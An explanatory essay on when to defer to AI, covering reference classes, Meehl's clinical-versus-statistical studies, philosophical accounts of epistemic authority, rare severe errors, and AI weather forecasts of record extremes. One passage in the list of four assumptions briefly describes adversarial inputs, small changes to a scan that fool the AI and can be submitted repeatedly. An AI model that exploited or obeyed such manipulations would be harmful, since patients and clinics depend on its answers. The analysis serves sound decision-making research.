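# Average accuracy and rare, shifted, correlated and adversarial errors in deferring to AI

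## What does an AI's average accuracy measure, and why is it a reason to defer?

Deference to AI means acting on an AI's answer in place of one's own judgement. People usually justify it by comparing error rates. Suppose a clinic has an AI that looks for tumours in scans and gets 1% of them wrong, and a doctor who gets 5% of the same scans wrong. If the doctor calls a scan clear and the AI marks a tumour, someone who knows only the two error rates should go with the AI, and should do the same whenever the two disagree. Banks, courts and employers face the same choice when a program with a better record than their own staff offers an answer. The reasoning is older than AI. Social scientists were already comparing experts with simple scoring formulas in the 1920s, and their dispute produced much of the evidence for deferring and some of the best-known doubts about it.

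### Average accuracy and its reference class

An AI's average accuracy is the share of a stated set of cases on which it is right, with each case counting equally. The clinic's AI, with its 1% error rate, has an average accuracy of 99%. The set of cases is called the reference class, and the figure means little without it. Suppose the makers tested the AI on 10,000 scans, 9,000 from ordinary patients and 1,000 from patients with metal implants, and it erred on 45 of the ordinary scans and 55 of the others. Its error rate is 1% overall, 0.5% for ordinary patients and 5.5% for patients with implants. At a clinic where half the patients had implants, it would be about 3%. Each rate is correct for its own reference class, and 5.5% is the relevant one for a patient with an implant.

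Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, use life insurance to show that a person's probability of an outcome depends on the class he is placed in. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose work started the modern debate, was 75 at the time. An actuary estimating his chance of dying within the year would start from the figure for white men of that age, raise it for a damaged heart valve, lower it for his daily five-mile walk, and raise it again for a thickened heart muscle. Each number is a true frequency for its class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still holds enough cases for a stable frequency. Grove and Meehl think this unsatisfactory as it stands, because stability increases gradually with sample size and narrow classes quickly run out of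 cases. Ten yes-or-no facts split a population into 1,024 groups.

### The simple argument for deferring

In decision theory, a loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. Suppose every error has a loss of 1, every right answer has a loss of 0, and the next 1,000 scans resemble the ones in the test. Following the doctor on all of them then has an expected loss of 50, and following the AI has an expected loss of 10. Following the AI on a randomly chosen share *f* of the scans, and the doctor on the rest, has an expected loss of 50 − 40*f*, which is lowest when *f* is 1. A clinic that sometimes sides with the doctor for the sake of balance should therefore expect more errors than one that always follows the AI.

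The AI is also usually right when it and the doctor disagree. Suppose the only possible answers are "tumour" and "no tumour". If the AI and the doctor never err on the same scan, they disagree on 60 scans in 1,000, and the AI is right on 50 of those. If five of the AI's errors are also the doctor's, they disagree on 50 and the AI is right on 45. So when they disagree, the doctor is right at most one time in six, and a doctor who overrules the AI every time brings the error rate back to the doctor's 5%.

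This argument assumes that the doctor cannot tell one disagreement from another. If the doctor knew that the AI does badly on scans with implants, and erred on only 3% of those scans, the clinic could defer to the AI only on ordinary scans and make 75 errors in 10,000 instead of 100. The argument then applies separately to each class of scan, and it is still better to defer to whoever has the better record in each. Philosophers also ask whether a better record gives an adviser authority over someone else's judgement, which the arithmetic does not settle.

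### Statistical against clinical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl asked how often experts do worse than a rule in this way. By clinical prediction he meant a specialist weighing the facts informally, in the head. Statistical, or actuarial, prediction uses a formula or table built on the rates of past outcomes. Mechanical prediction is a broader term that covers any fixed procedure, statistical or otherwise. As Recht (2025) stresses in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl confined his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data, and he thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

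The earliest comparison was made in Illinois in 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner up for parole, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and counted the favourable ones. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, but accounts of their accuracy differ. According to Recht, the count was right about 51% of the men predicted to violate parole, compared with 30% and 51% for two psychiatrists, and there was little difference in accuracy on the men predicted to succeed. Grove and Meehl describe three psychiatrists, who were slightly more accurate than the count on successes and much less accurate on failures. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable fraction of the men undecided, while the count produced a forecast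 for every man. Forecasters can get a higher hit rate by skipping the hard cases.

In two other early studies, an equation and a rating scale matched or beat experts who had advantages over them. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They were as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men. Phyllis Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, many of them vague clinical impressions. It was right on 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, and on 85% of those who did not improve, against 49%. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, which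 probably raised the psychiatrists' measured accuracy.

About 20 such studies existed by 1954, and Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every one. Grove then searched for every English-language study since the 1920s that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour. He found 136, with 617 separate comparisons, and counted a difference as decisive only if it was about as large as the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The eight had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or profession, that would suggest where experts might do better. Experience and training made little or no difference. In most of the studies the clinicians had all of the formula's data and more, and the formula never had extra information.

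The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, appeared in 2000. It found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Recht cites a second meta-analysis, from 2006, in which 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 38% came out about even and 10% favoured clinicians. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout generalise from this record to a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling", which states that, given the same evidence, statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts, and typically more so.

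The evidence better supports the "at least as reliably" part of that rule, since nearly half of Grove's studies were ties. Grove and Meehl count ties for the formula because it usually costs less to run. Although a few of the studies used early AI, many of the formulas were short sums that a clerk could check by hand, so the studies are better evidence of the weakness of unaided judgement than of how a large modern AI goes wrong.

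### Why the formula wins, and the broken leg

Recht argues that the result was close to inevitable once everyone agreed to score forecasts by their average, and calls the game rigged because that choice already settles which method is best. If 200 past patients have identical records and 140 of them recovered, the best forecast from the record alone is recovery for all 200, which is right 140 times. A clinician who tries to pick out the 60 failures, with nothing in the record to tell them apart, can expect to be right on 98 of the 140 predictions of recovery and 18 of the 60 predictions of failure, or 116 in all. The same reasoning holds for every group of patients with identical records and for other ways of scoring each forecast, so the best forecast depends only on the group's past rate and the scoring rule. The proof assumes that future patients recover at the same rates as past ones.

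A clinician's natural reply is that the record is missing a relevant fact about some patients. In the standard example, which Meehl himself supplied, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the forecaster then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would still rely on the formula's prediction. Grove and Meehl also concede that although each such fact may be rare, there may be a great many different ones, and the patients they apply to could together make up a sizeable share of the total.

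Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Where the clinician and the formula agree, their hit rates are identical. If clinicians were right more often than not when they overruled the formula, they would beat it overall, and the studies show that they do not. So their overrulings tend to be wrong. Grove and Meehl think the example of the cast is misleading because the fact is certain and its effect on cinema-going is nearly certain, while forecasts of suicide or reoffending seldom involve either kind of certainty. But their argument applies to disagreements as a whole. They admit that a few good overrulings could be hidden among many bad ones that come from careless weighing of ordinary facts, in which case telling clinicians never to overrule would make matters worse. They suggest a high threshold for overruling and say they know of no study of the question.

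They worry less that a formula from one clinic may fail in another. If it beats clinicians by 20% in several studies, it would still be ahead after losing 10% in a new clinic, unless the new patients are extremely different from the old ones. A clerk could confirm this by counting the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases. The count would reveal a large drop in average accuracy, but it would probably miss an error that occurs once in ten thousand cases. Recht is more pessimistic about changes over time than they are about moving between clinics, because populations change faster than people update the rules. Medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years.

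### Four assumptions

The simple argument for deferring holds only if four things are true.

- Every error costs the same. If the AI's few errors are missed cancers and the doctor's many are false alarms that lead to a second scan, the lower error rate can go with the greater harm; a rare error that costs far more than an ordinary one is a tail error, and whether such errors outweigh a better average depends on how rare and how costly they are.
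- New cases resemble the tested ones. A new scanner or a different mix of patients produces a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in testing and those in use, and the AI may do badly on an out-of-distribution case, one unlike any in its training or testing.
- Errors do not strike everyone at once. If hundreds of clinics rely on one model, a situation known as monoculture, a tumour type that it misreads goes unnoticed in all of them, and their errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than chance would predict.
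- Nobody chooses the cases in order to cause errors. Someone who learns which small change to a scan fools the AI can submit such scans, known as adversarial inputs, as often as they like, and the 1% then says nothing about how often the AI will fail.

Unlike the other problems, correlation doesn't change the expected number of errors. If a hundred clinics each have a 1% error rate, the expected total is the same whether or not their errors happen together. Correlation makes the total vary more, so many months with few errors may precede one with a great many. This matters to the argument when a hundred simultaneous errors do more harm than a hundred scattered ones, for instance because there is no unaffected clinic nearby to notice the problem.

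The older studies did little to test any of this. Their hit rates counted every miss equally, the formula and the clinicians were compared on the same people, and the freshmen in Sarbin's study had no reason to try to mislead the equation.

### Human checks

The common safeguard is a human check, in which a person reviews the AI's answer or action and can reject it before it takes effect. The check's catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that it stops. Rejecting a right answer is called a false override. Suppose the doctor reviews the AI's verdicts on 1,000 scans, 10 of them wrong, and rejects six of the wrong ones along with 20 of the 990 right ones. The catch rate is 60%, but the clinic ends up with 24 errors, compared with 10 without the check. If the doctor had rejected only two right answers, six errors would have remained, fewer than either the AI or the doctor makes alone. Researchers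 call such a result complementarity.

So if missed cancers and false alarms are equally bad, having a doctor check the AI's yes-or-no answers helps only if the doctor stops more errors than they add. This is hard when the AI is accurate, because nearly every answer the doctor reviews is already right. At a 1% error rate, a doctor who catches every wrong answer but also rejects just over 1% of the right ones cancels the benefit. If a missed cancer is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the same check may be well worth having. The clinic still needs to know which errors the doctor catches, because a catch rate is also an average over a particular set of cases. A doctor who catches nine in ten ordinary errors may catch none of the rare ones.

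## Does being more reliable make an AI an authority?

A doctor who sides with the AI because of its better record can either drop her own view of the scan or keep it and give the AI's answer more weight. The choice matters most when the AI makes one of its rare errors, because a doctor who has dropped her own view has little basis for noticing the error. Philosophers have long debated the same choice about human experts. They call a source an epistemic authority for someone when it is so much better placed to know than she is that she has a special reason to believe what it says.

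### Replacing one's own reasons

Preemption is the view that an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons and judgement about what to do. For example, a driver who accepts the engineers' speed limit for a bend does not average it with her own guess. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about governments and laws. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (Himma, 2007) sets out his theory as three claims. The first is preemption. The second is that an authority's directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the subject. The third is that an authority is legitimate to the extent that people do better by those reasons when they follow it than when they judge for themselves.

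Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book extended the theory from action to belief. Baril's review, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, gives its main conditions. The authority's belief becomes a reason that replaces the follower's other reasons instead of adding to them. This holds whatever the belief's content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the follower would have had reason to believe the opposite. The follower is entitled to defer if she conscientiously judges that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive her own later reflection than one she works out herself. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, so an AI would not need a mind to be one.

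Sympathetic readers dispute parts of Zagzebski's account. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts that an authority's word preempts one's own reasons but denies that Raz's justification for obeying governments explains why believing experts is rational. Baril suspects that some people would reach beliefs they can live with by relying on themselves, especially in morals and religion, where understanding one's reasons is part of living well.

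The main argument for preemption is the track record, the same reasoning that told the clinic to follow its AI every time. The clinic's figures support it as far as the final answer goes, but they also show what replacement throws away. If the AI and the doctor err independently of each other, they disagree on 59 scans in 1,000. A doctor who weighs both opinions correctly still ends up with the AI's answer every time, but with a one-in-six doubt about those 59. Ordering a second scan for those patients would reach, on average, 9.5 of the AI's 10 errors. A doctor who has replaced her reasons is 99% sure about all 1,000 patients and has no cause to order any. (If the two tend to err on the same scans, the second scans reach fewer errors.)

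### Lange's case for keeping them

Lange (2025) gives the fullest application of this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, on which a source is an authority for a person, in some domain and for some goal such as true belief, if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach the goal, and if that ability comes from its being in a substantially better position to know. Lange thinks some AIs qualify because they already give reliable advice in roles that call for expertise, outperform people at some narrow tasks, and detect patterns that no person could. Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to intend to communicate them. Lange argues against this requirement on the grounds that AIs plainly seem to serve as authorities already.

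He then considers "AI preemptionism", the view that a user should replace her own reasons with such an AI's output. The view has strong appeal because an AI in a narrow field does not tire, has no career to protect and can improve faster than a person. But he thinks three standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI.

One problem is uncritical deference. No authority knows everything, and a layperson sometimes knows a relevant fact that the expert doesn't. If an AI is opaque and has an excellent record, users may assume it has already taken such a fact into account. Lange expects them to think it infallible and so end up worse off than if they had deferred to a human expert, whose mistakes are easier to detect.

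Another problem is entrenchment. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community, because they have given up the reasons they would need to question its leaders. Lange adds that AIs can shape what their users see, and that they lack the signs by which people recognise a failing expert, such as hesitation or incoherence. This objection applies better to a system that selects someone's news than to one that reads scans. It applies only partly to chatbots, which do hedge and offer explanations, although a fluent explanation need not reflect how the answer was produced.

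Deferring to an AI can also mean losing one's own grounds for a judgment. A doctor who adopts a colleague's diagnosis can usually reconstruct some of the reasoning because they have similar training. If she adopts an opaque AI's verdict and stops considering her own reasoning, she gives up her grounds for a diagnosis without gaining any from the AI.

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is a contributory reason that the user combines with her own. In practice she defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference in any of four situations:

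- the question lies outside the AI's validated domain;
- there is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- she has an independent reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In the last situation she can give the AI the missing information and ask again, or weigh her reason against its answer herself.

When none of the four conditions applies, the rule gives the same answer as preemption. Preemptionists can also accept much of the list, since evidence that a source is biased or working outside its competence is a reason not to treat it as an authority at all. The main disagreement is therefore about the user's own reasons concerning the particular case, which is the broken-leg problem again. Grove and Meehl found that clinicians who overruled a formula tended to be wrong, which counts against a generous reading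 of the fourth condition. Lange's wording excludes some of these bad overrulings, because a doctor who only weighs the same facts differently has found nothing that the AI missed. But he does not say how strong the new reason must be, and it is hard to know what an opaque AI has taken into account.

Preemption looks weakest when the authority's answer is absurd. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* discusses expert judgements so outrageous that a layperson can see they are false. Suppose a tumour-detecting AI reports a tumour in a scan of an empty table. On the total-evidence view, the user's own confidence outweighs the report. A preemptionist can answer that the absurdity shows the AI is not an authority on this scan, but the user discovered that by using her own judgement of the scan, which she was supposed to have set aside. Keeping one's own reasons is an easy way to guard against such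 errors, but it helps much less when a wrong answer looks just like the correct ones.

Lange claims that his view would also keep experts in practice, because they must stay alert for exceptions. He offers no data for this, and a doctor who defers by default on 99 scans in 100 may get little practice. He concedes that the view is demanding, since an AI must show sustained accuracy, have some mechanism for ongoing checks and let users detect when an exception applies. Few current systems do all this, though he thinks some medical imaging AIs come close after rigorous clinical validation.

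### Expert, authority or tool

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that accuracy could ever make an AI an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities of the knower. On their account, an expert must understand the subject and exercise intellectual abilities, and AIs do neither. A hybrid of person and machine, which emerges when someone successfully makes the AI part of her own thinking, can become an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer is then owed to the hybrid. Their position on authority is a little softer, since AIs can hold "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, *New Publication*.

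A sensible person trusts a thermometer over the back of her hand, even though the thermometer understands nothing. Similarly, we can have reason to use an AI's accurate answers even if it doesn't understand them. Understanding matters more in unusual cases, because someone who understands why a method works can sometimes tell when it will fail. Experiments are needed to determine whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone.

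The philosopher Rico Hauswald proposed in 2025 to redefine an authority as anything that gives strong enough indications of the truth that one should believe accordingly. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees, which reduces authority to mere reliability. Bell proposes leaving the definitions alone and reasoning about an AI as if it were a human witness, unless the two differ in a way that matters to the question. For example, someone choosing between two AIs would compare them as they would rival experts, by their past records, their biases, and whether other experts agree with them. Bell lists the possibility of hacking as a feature of AI with no human counterpart, but does not think it affects this choice. That is hard to accept when someone has a motive to tamper with one of the AIs.

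A different argument for keeping AI as a tool concerns what it is accurate at. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) build on Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the practice the doctor gives patients access to. They argue that medicine looks for causes it can ground empirically, while medical AI finds statistically accurate correlations. They conclude that until medicine finds a way to accommodate that difference, AI should be subordinate to medical practice and serve as one of the doctor's instruments.

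The argument is strongest for treatment decisions. Suppose doctors give a certain drug mainly to their sickest patients. An AI could then correctly use the drug as a sign that a patient is likely to die, and a doctor who took the forecast as advice to stop the drug might kill people. The forecasts could be 99% accurate and still not show what happens when treatment changes. The argument is weaker for reading scans, because the clinic mostly wants to know whether there is a tumour, and a dependable correlation is enough for that.

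### One answer, several reliabilities

An AI's reliability in a domain depends on which of its cases are counted, though all these accounts treat it as a single figure. Suppose a clinic tests an AI on 10,000 photographs of moles, 140 of which show melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI labels 200 photographs "melanoma" and is right about 120 of them, or 60%. It labels the other 9,800 "harmless" and misses 20 melanomas. It makes 100 errors in total, so its average accuracy is 99%.

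The AI labels a new patient's mole "melanoma". It was right in 99% of all its past answers and in 60% of its past "melanoma" answers. Both figures apply to her diagnosis because it belongs to both groups.

Suppose also that the clinic's dermatologist was right on 95% of the photographs, but on only 75% of the 200 that the AI labelled "melanoma". The AI is then the authority if we go by overall accuracy, but the dermatologist is the authority when the AI answers "melanoma". Following the AI when it says "harmless" and the dermatologist otherwise would have produced 70 errors instead of 100.

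Narrower classes can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the patient is under 30 and the AI gave its answer a high confidence score. On the test's 40 "melanoma" answers about people under 30, the AI was right 45% of the time and the dermatologist 70%. On its 50 high-confidence "melanoma" answers, the AI was right 90% of the time and the dermatologist 80%. This patient belongs to both groups, but only three of the test photographs do. Assuming that youth and high confidence affect the odds independently gives about 83% for the AI and about 76% for the dermatologist, but three photographs are far too few to test that assumption.

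### Which class should decide

A similar problem arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gives the example of a woman named Smith who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. Her belief that it is a maple comes from vision, which is fairly reliable. It also comes from recognising the characteristic look of maple leaves, which is more reliable, and from classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable, although in this case the obstruction is glass. Reliabilism can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone decides which of these descriptions counts.

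Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a principle instead of picking a description case by case, its verdicts must be plausible, and it must not use some other standard, such as good evidence, under the name of reliability. Everyday categories fail because each belief falls under many of them and because they are too broad. For example, a hasty glance is enough to establish that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories do not single out one description either, since one act of seeing is at once an electrochemical, an organic and a visual process. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

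Rejecting the view that probabilities are frequencies does not avoid the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival interpretations, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief, face versions of it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, responds similarly to a proposal that doctors treat a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief, arguing that doctors must still decide which objective considerations to use.

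The first condition of Lange's rule has the same problem, because a user cannot tell whether a question lies outside the validated domain until someone has said how finely to divide domains. The patient under 30 falls within "photographs of moles", but the rule would send her to the dermatologist if "photographs of moles on people under 30" counted as a separate domain. Keren, in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, notes a similar mismatch with human experts, whose expertise covers a broad field while their authority has a much finer scope.

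The clinic can decide whether to defer without solving the philosophers' problem, because it only needs to know who does better, and often every reasonable class gives the same result. If the AI beat the dermatologist among the young, among the old and at every level of confidence, the choice of class would change the size of its lead but not the decision. A class is reasonable if the clinic can recognise its members before the outcome is known, if it holds enough cases, and if nobody picked it for the result. Conee and Feldman compare picking descriptions afterwards to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then deciding what is suitable by looking at the winners. A company that advertises 99% and a critic who quotes only the 45% may both be picking a class for its result.

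Data can settle some conflicts between forecasts for large classes of cases. If one AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 90% chance of melanoma and another gives each of them 60%, at least one forecast must be off by 15 points or more, and the clinic can find out which and correct it. Small classes provide too little data for this. If the test had contained five "melanoma" answers about moles on the sole of the foot, four of them right, the AI's true rate there could be anything from about 30% to over 99%. If a type of mole never appeared in the test, the clinic has no record of the AI's accuracy on it. Accuracy often falls on unfamiliar cases, and the dermatologist may have studied that type.

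## When do rare severe errors outweigh a better average?

In the simple argument for deferring, every error had a loss of 1. If some errors are worse than others, the clinic has to compare expected losses instead of error counts. The expected loss is the rate of each kind of error times its loss, summed over all kinds. Suppose, as before, that the doctor errs on 5% of scans and the AI on 1%. All the doctor's errors have a loss of 1, as do the AI's errors on 0.9% of scans. The AI's remaining errors, on 0.1% of scans, are missed cancers, each with a larger loss, *K*.

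Over 1,000 scans the doctor's expected loss is 50 and the AI's is 9 + *K*, where *K* is how many times as bad a missed cancer is as an ordinary error. The two are equal when *K* is 41. If *K* is 20, the AI's loss is 29 and the clinic should defer to it. If *K* is 100, the AI's loss is 109, and its one missed cancer per 1,000 scans makes it the worse choice even though it makes a fifth as many errors as the doctor.

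### The person's severe errors count too

Doctors also miss cancers. Suppose the doctor's 5% error rate includes severe errors on 0.05% of all scans, half the AI's rate of severe errors. Over 10,000 scans, the doctor's loss is then 495 + 5*K* and the AI's is 90 + 10*K*, so the break-even *K* rises to 81.

| Cost of a severe error (*K*) | AI's loss per 10,000 scans | Doctor's loss, no severe errors | Doctor's loss, five severe errors |
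|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 290 | 500 | 595 |
| 41 | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| 81 | 900 | 500 | 900 |
| 200 | 2,090 | 500 | 1,495 |

In general, the break-even value of *K* is 1 plus the gap in overall error rates divided by the gap in severe error rates. That gives 1 + 4/0.1 = 41 in the first case and 1 + 4/0.05 = 81 in the second. If the doctor made severe errors as often as the AI, deferring would be better at any value of *K*. So a list of an AI's worst errors is not enough to show that people should stop deferring to it. We also need to know how often the people it would replace make errors of the same kind.

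The result is very sensitive to the severe error rates, which are the hardest numbers to measure. If the AI's true rate were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, with its overall error rate still 1%, the break-even *K* would fall from 81 to about 28. *K* itself is also uncertain, because it is an average over severe errors that may differ enormously. If 99 severe errors in 100 each cause a loss of 50 and the last causes a loss of 10,000, the average is about 150, but a clinic that has not yet seen the worst one would estimate 50. Finally, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 1, but a hospital that a single disaster could close has reason to give the rare loss more weight.

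### Jagged reliability

Researchers call an AI "jagged" when it does well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why users of such an AI might meet more error than its average suggests. It compares the AI to a bridge whose pylons are tasks the AI can do correctly, with planks between them that sag more over longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

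In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the AI has the right answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between these points the right answer drifts randomly, so it is harder to predict further from a known point. The AI's best guess follows a straight line between the known answers on either side. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which is zero at either end and highest in the middle. Its average over the gap is *X*/6.

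The average gap is 1/λ long, but tasks fall in gaps that average 2/λ, because long gaps cover more of the line. The expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the value calculated from the average gap. Gans uses *q* for the squared error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it, so *q* is lower when the stakes are higher. A user who cannot tell which tasks fall in long gaps should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can tell could use it only on the safe tasks, and would benefit however high the stakes.

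In this model, scaling means adding more known points. If the builders double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, and the average span under the walker falls from 6.8 metres to 3.4. But the long spans still make up 80% of the distance and are still four times as long as the short ones. The average error falls while the unevenness stays the same, and Gans thinks this helps explain why AIs with much better test scores still fail in surprising ways.

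This claim is about the size of the worst errors relative to the average, and severe errors can still become much rarer. Suppose the average squared error equals the user's tolerance *q*. Gans's formulas then imply that nearly 40% of tasks exceed the tolerance. If the user keeps doing the same work, five times as many known points would cut the average to a fifth and the share of tasks over the tolerance to about 0.3%. If users moved on to more demanding work and their tolerance also fell to a fifth, the share would return to nearly 40%. Severe errors would also persist if the new points kept landing where the AI was already good. Gans's basic model spreads new points evenly, but he notes that real coverage varies and that hard regions could persist.

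The doubling also depends on how the average was computed. If the clinic measured its 1% on a random sample of its own patients, the figure already includes the long gaps in proportion to how often patients fall into them. The paradox matters when a company tests its AI mostly on kinds of cases that are well represented in its training data. Gans also assigns a fixed value to the alternative to using the AI, so his model leaves out gaps in the person's own knowledge.

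### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a good place to compare the rare severe errors of two kinds of forecaster, because both predict the same events and everyone learns the outcome within days. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather, and several are now more accurate on average than physics-based models. But the most damaging days, when warnings are most valuable, may be unlike anything in those decades.

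*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. The paper divides the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. It counts a heat record whenever a cell was hotter than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and defines cold and wind records the same way. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two readings a day in each cell, a heat record occurred in about one reading in 1,100, slightly less often than the clinic's AI misses a cancer.

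Over all cases, the AI models forecast wind better than HRES did, and GraphCast and Fuxi also forecast temperature better at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues think the models have something like a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. The average could hardly have revealed this weakness because, even if squared errors were ten times larger on heat records than elsewhere, those records would account for only about 1% of the total squared error.

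If forecasts are scored only on days that turned out extreme, a forecaster who predicts a record every day will look good. Zhang and colleagues discuss this known flaw and ran several further tests. HRES also did better in 2018, across seasons and climate zones, and on events chosen because HRES and GraphCast had both forecast a record.

The AI models in the study each produce a single forecast. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, an Uppsala University researcher who was not involved in the study, calls them an "older generation". Newer probabilistic models produce dozens of possible forecasts for the same day. Zhang and colleagues expected these newer models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same history, and Physics World reports that the team is now testing them.

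### Why training on squared error mutes extremes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, argue that the comparison was not like for like. Developers often train single-forecast AI models to minimise squared error, as they did with GraphCast. The forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

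Suppose the record for a town is 40°C, and the evidence gives a 90% chance that tomorrow will reach 35°C and a 10% chance that it will reach 43°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35.8°C, with an error of 5.76, compared with 6.4 for a forecast of 35°C and 57.6 for 43°C. A model that perfectly minimized expected squared error would therefore never forecast a record in this situation, and would be 7.2 degrees too low whenever one occurred. If the hotter outcome were 45°C, the best forecast would be 36°C and the shortfall would be 9 degrees. The shortfall therefore grows with the margin of the record even when the model has the odds exactly right, so the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found is not enough to show that the models' forecasts are capped. The developers of Pangu-Weather and Fuxi used absolute error instead of squared error. The best forecast is then the median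 outcome, here 35°C, which is even further below 43°C.

The averaged forecast also omits the chance of extreme heat, which a warning service needs. Suppose an unannounced heatwave is 20 times as bad as issuing a warning, and a warning prevents all the harm from the heat. The service should then warn whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5%. It would have no reason to warn if it saw only a forecast of 35.8°C, but it should warn if it knew there was a 10% chance of 43°C.

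HRES, by contrast, is a single run of a physical simulation and can land on 43°C. Wessel and colleagues conclude that its errors on records were smaller because of this difference in the type of forecast, not because of greater skill. The difference explains why the AI forecasts were too mild, but not why HRES did better. If HRES drew one outcome at the same odds, it would give 35°C nine times in ten, even for days that reached 43°C. Its average squared error on those days would be 57.6, against 51.8 for the averaged forecast. To do better, HRES must have had better information about the record days, leaned towards extreme forecasts, or benefited from the data used to score it. Wessel and colleagues report that on records in 2022 HRES was above the average of the Centre's other simulations more than 80% of the time. A run with no extra information or lean would be above it about half the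 time.

The result depends partly on the data used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring AI models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the models trained, and HRES against the Centre's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the Centre's estimate, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, rescored the 2020 forecasts, comparing every model with ERA5 and then with the Centre's estimate. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against the Centre's estimate. On observed wind records HRES had smaller errors against both, so the original finding holds up better for wind than for temperature.

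### Probabilistic AI and record heat

Wessel and colleagues then compared two probabilistic AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the Centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 simulations, using forecasts of land temperature in 2022 from 12 hours to five days ahead. They took the share of an ensemble's forecasts that exceeded the old record as the probability of a new one, and scored these probabilities with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). The comparison also included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely use the raw output.

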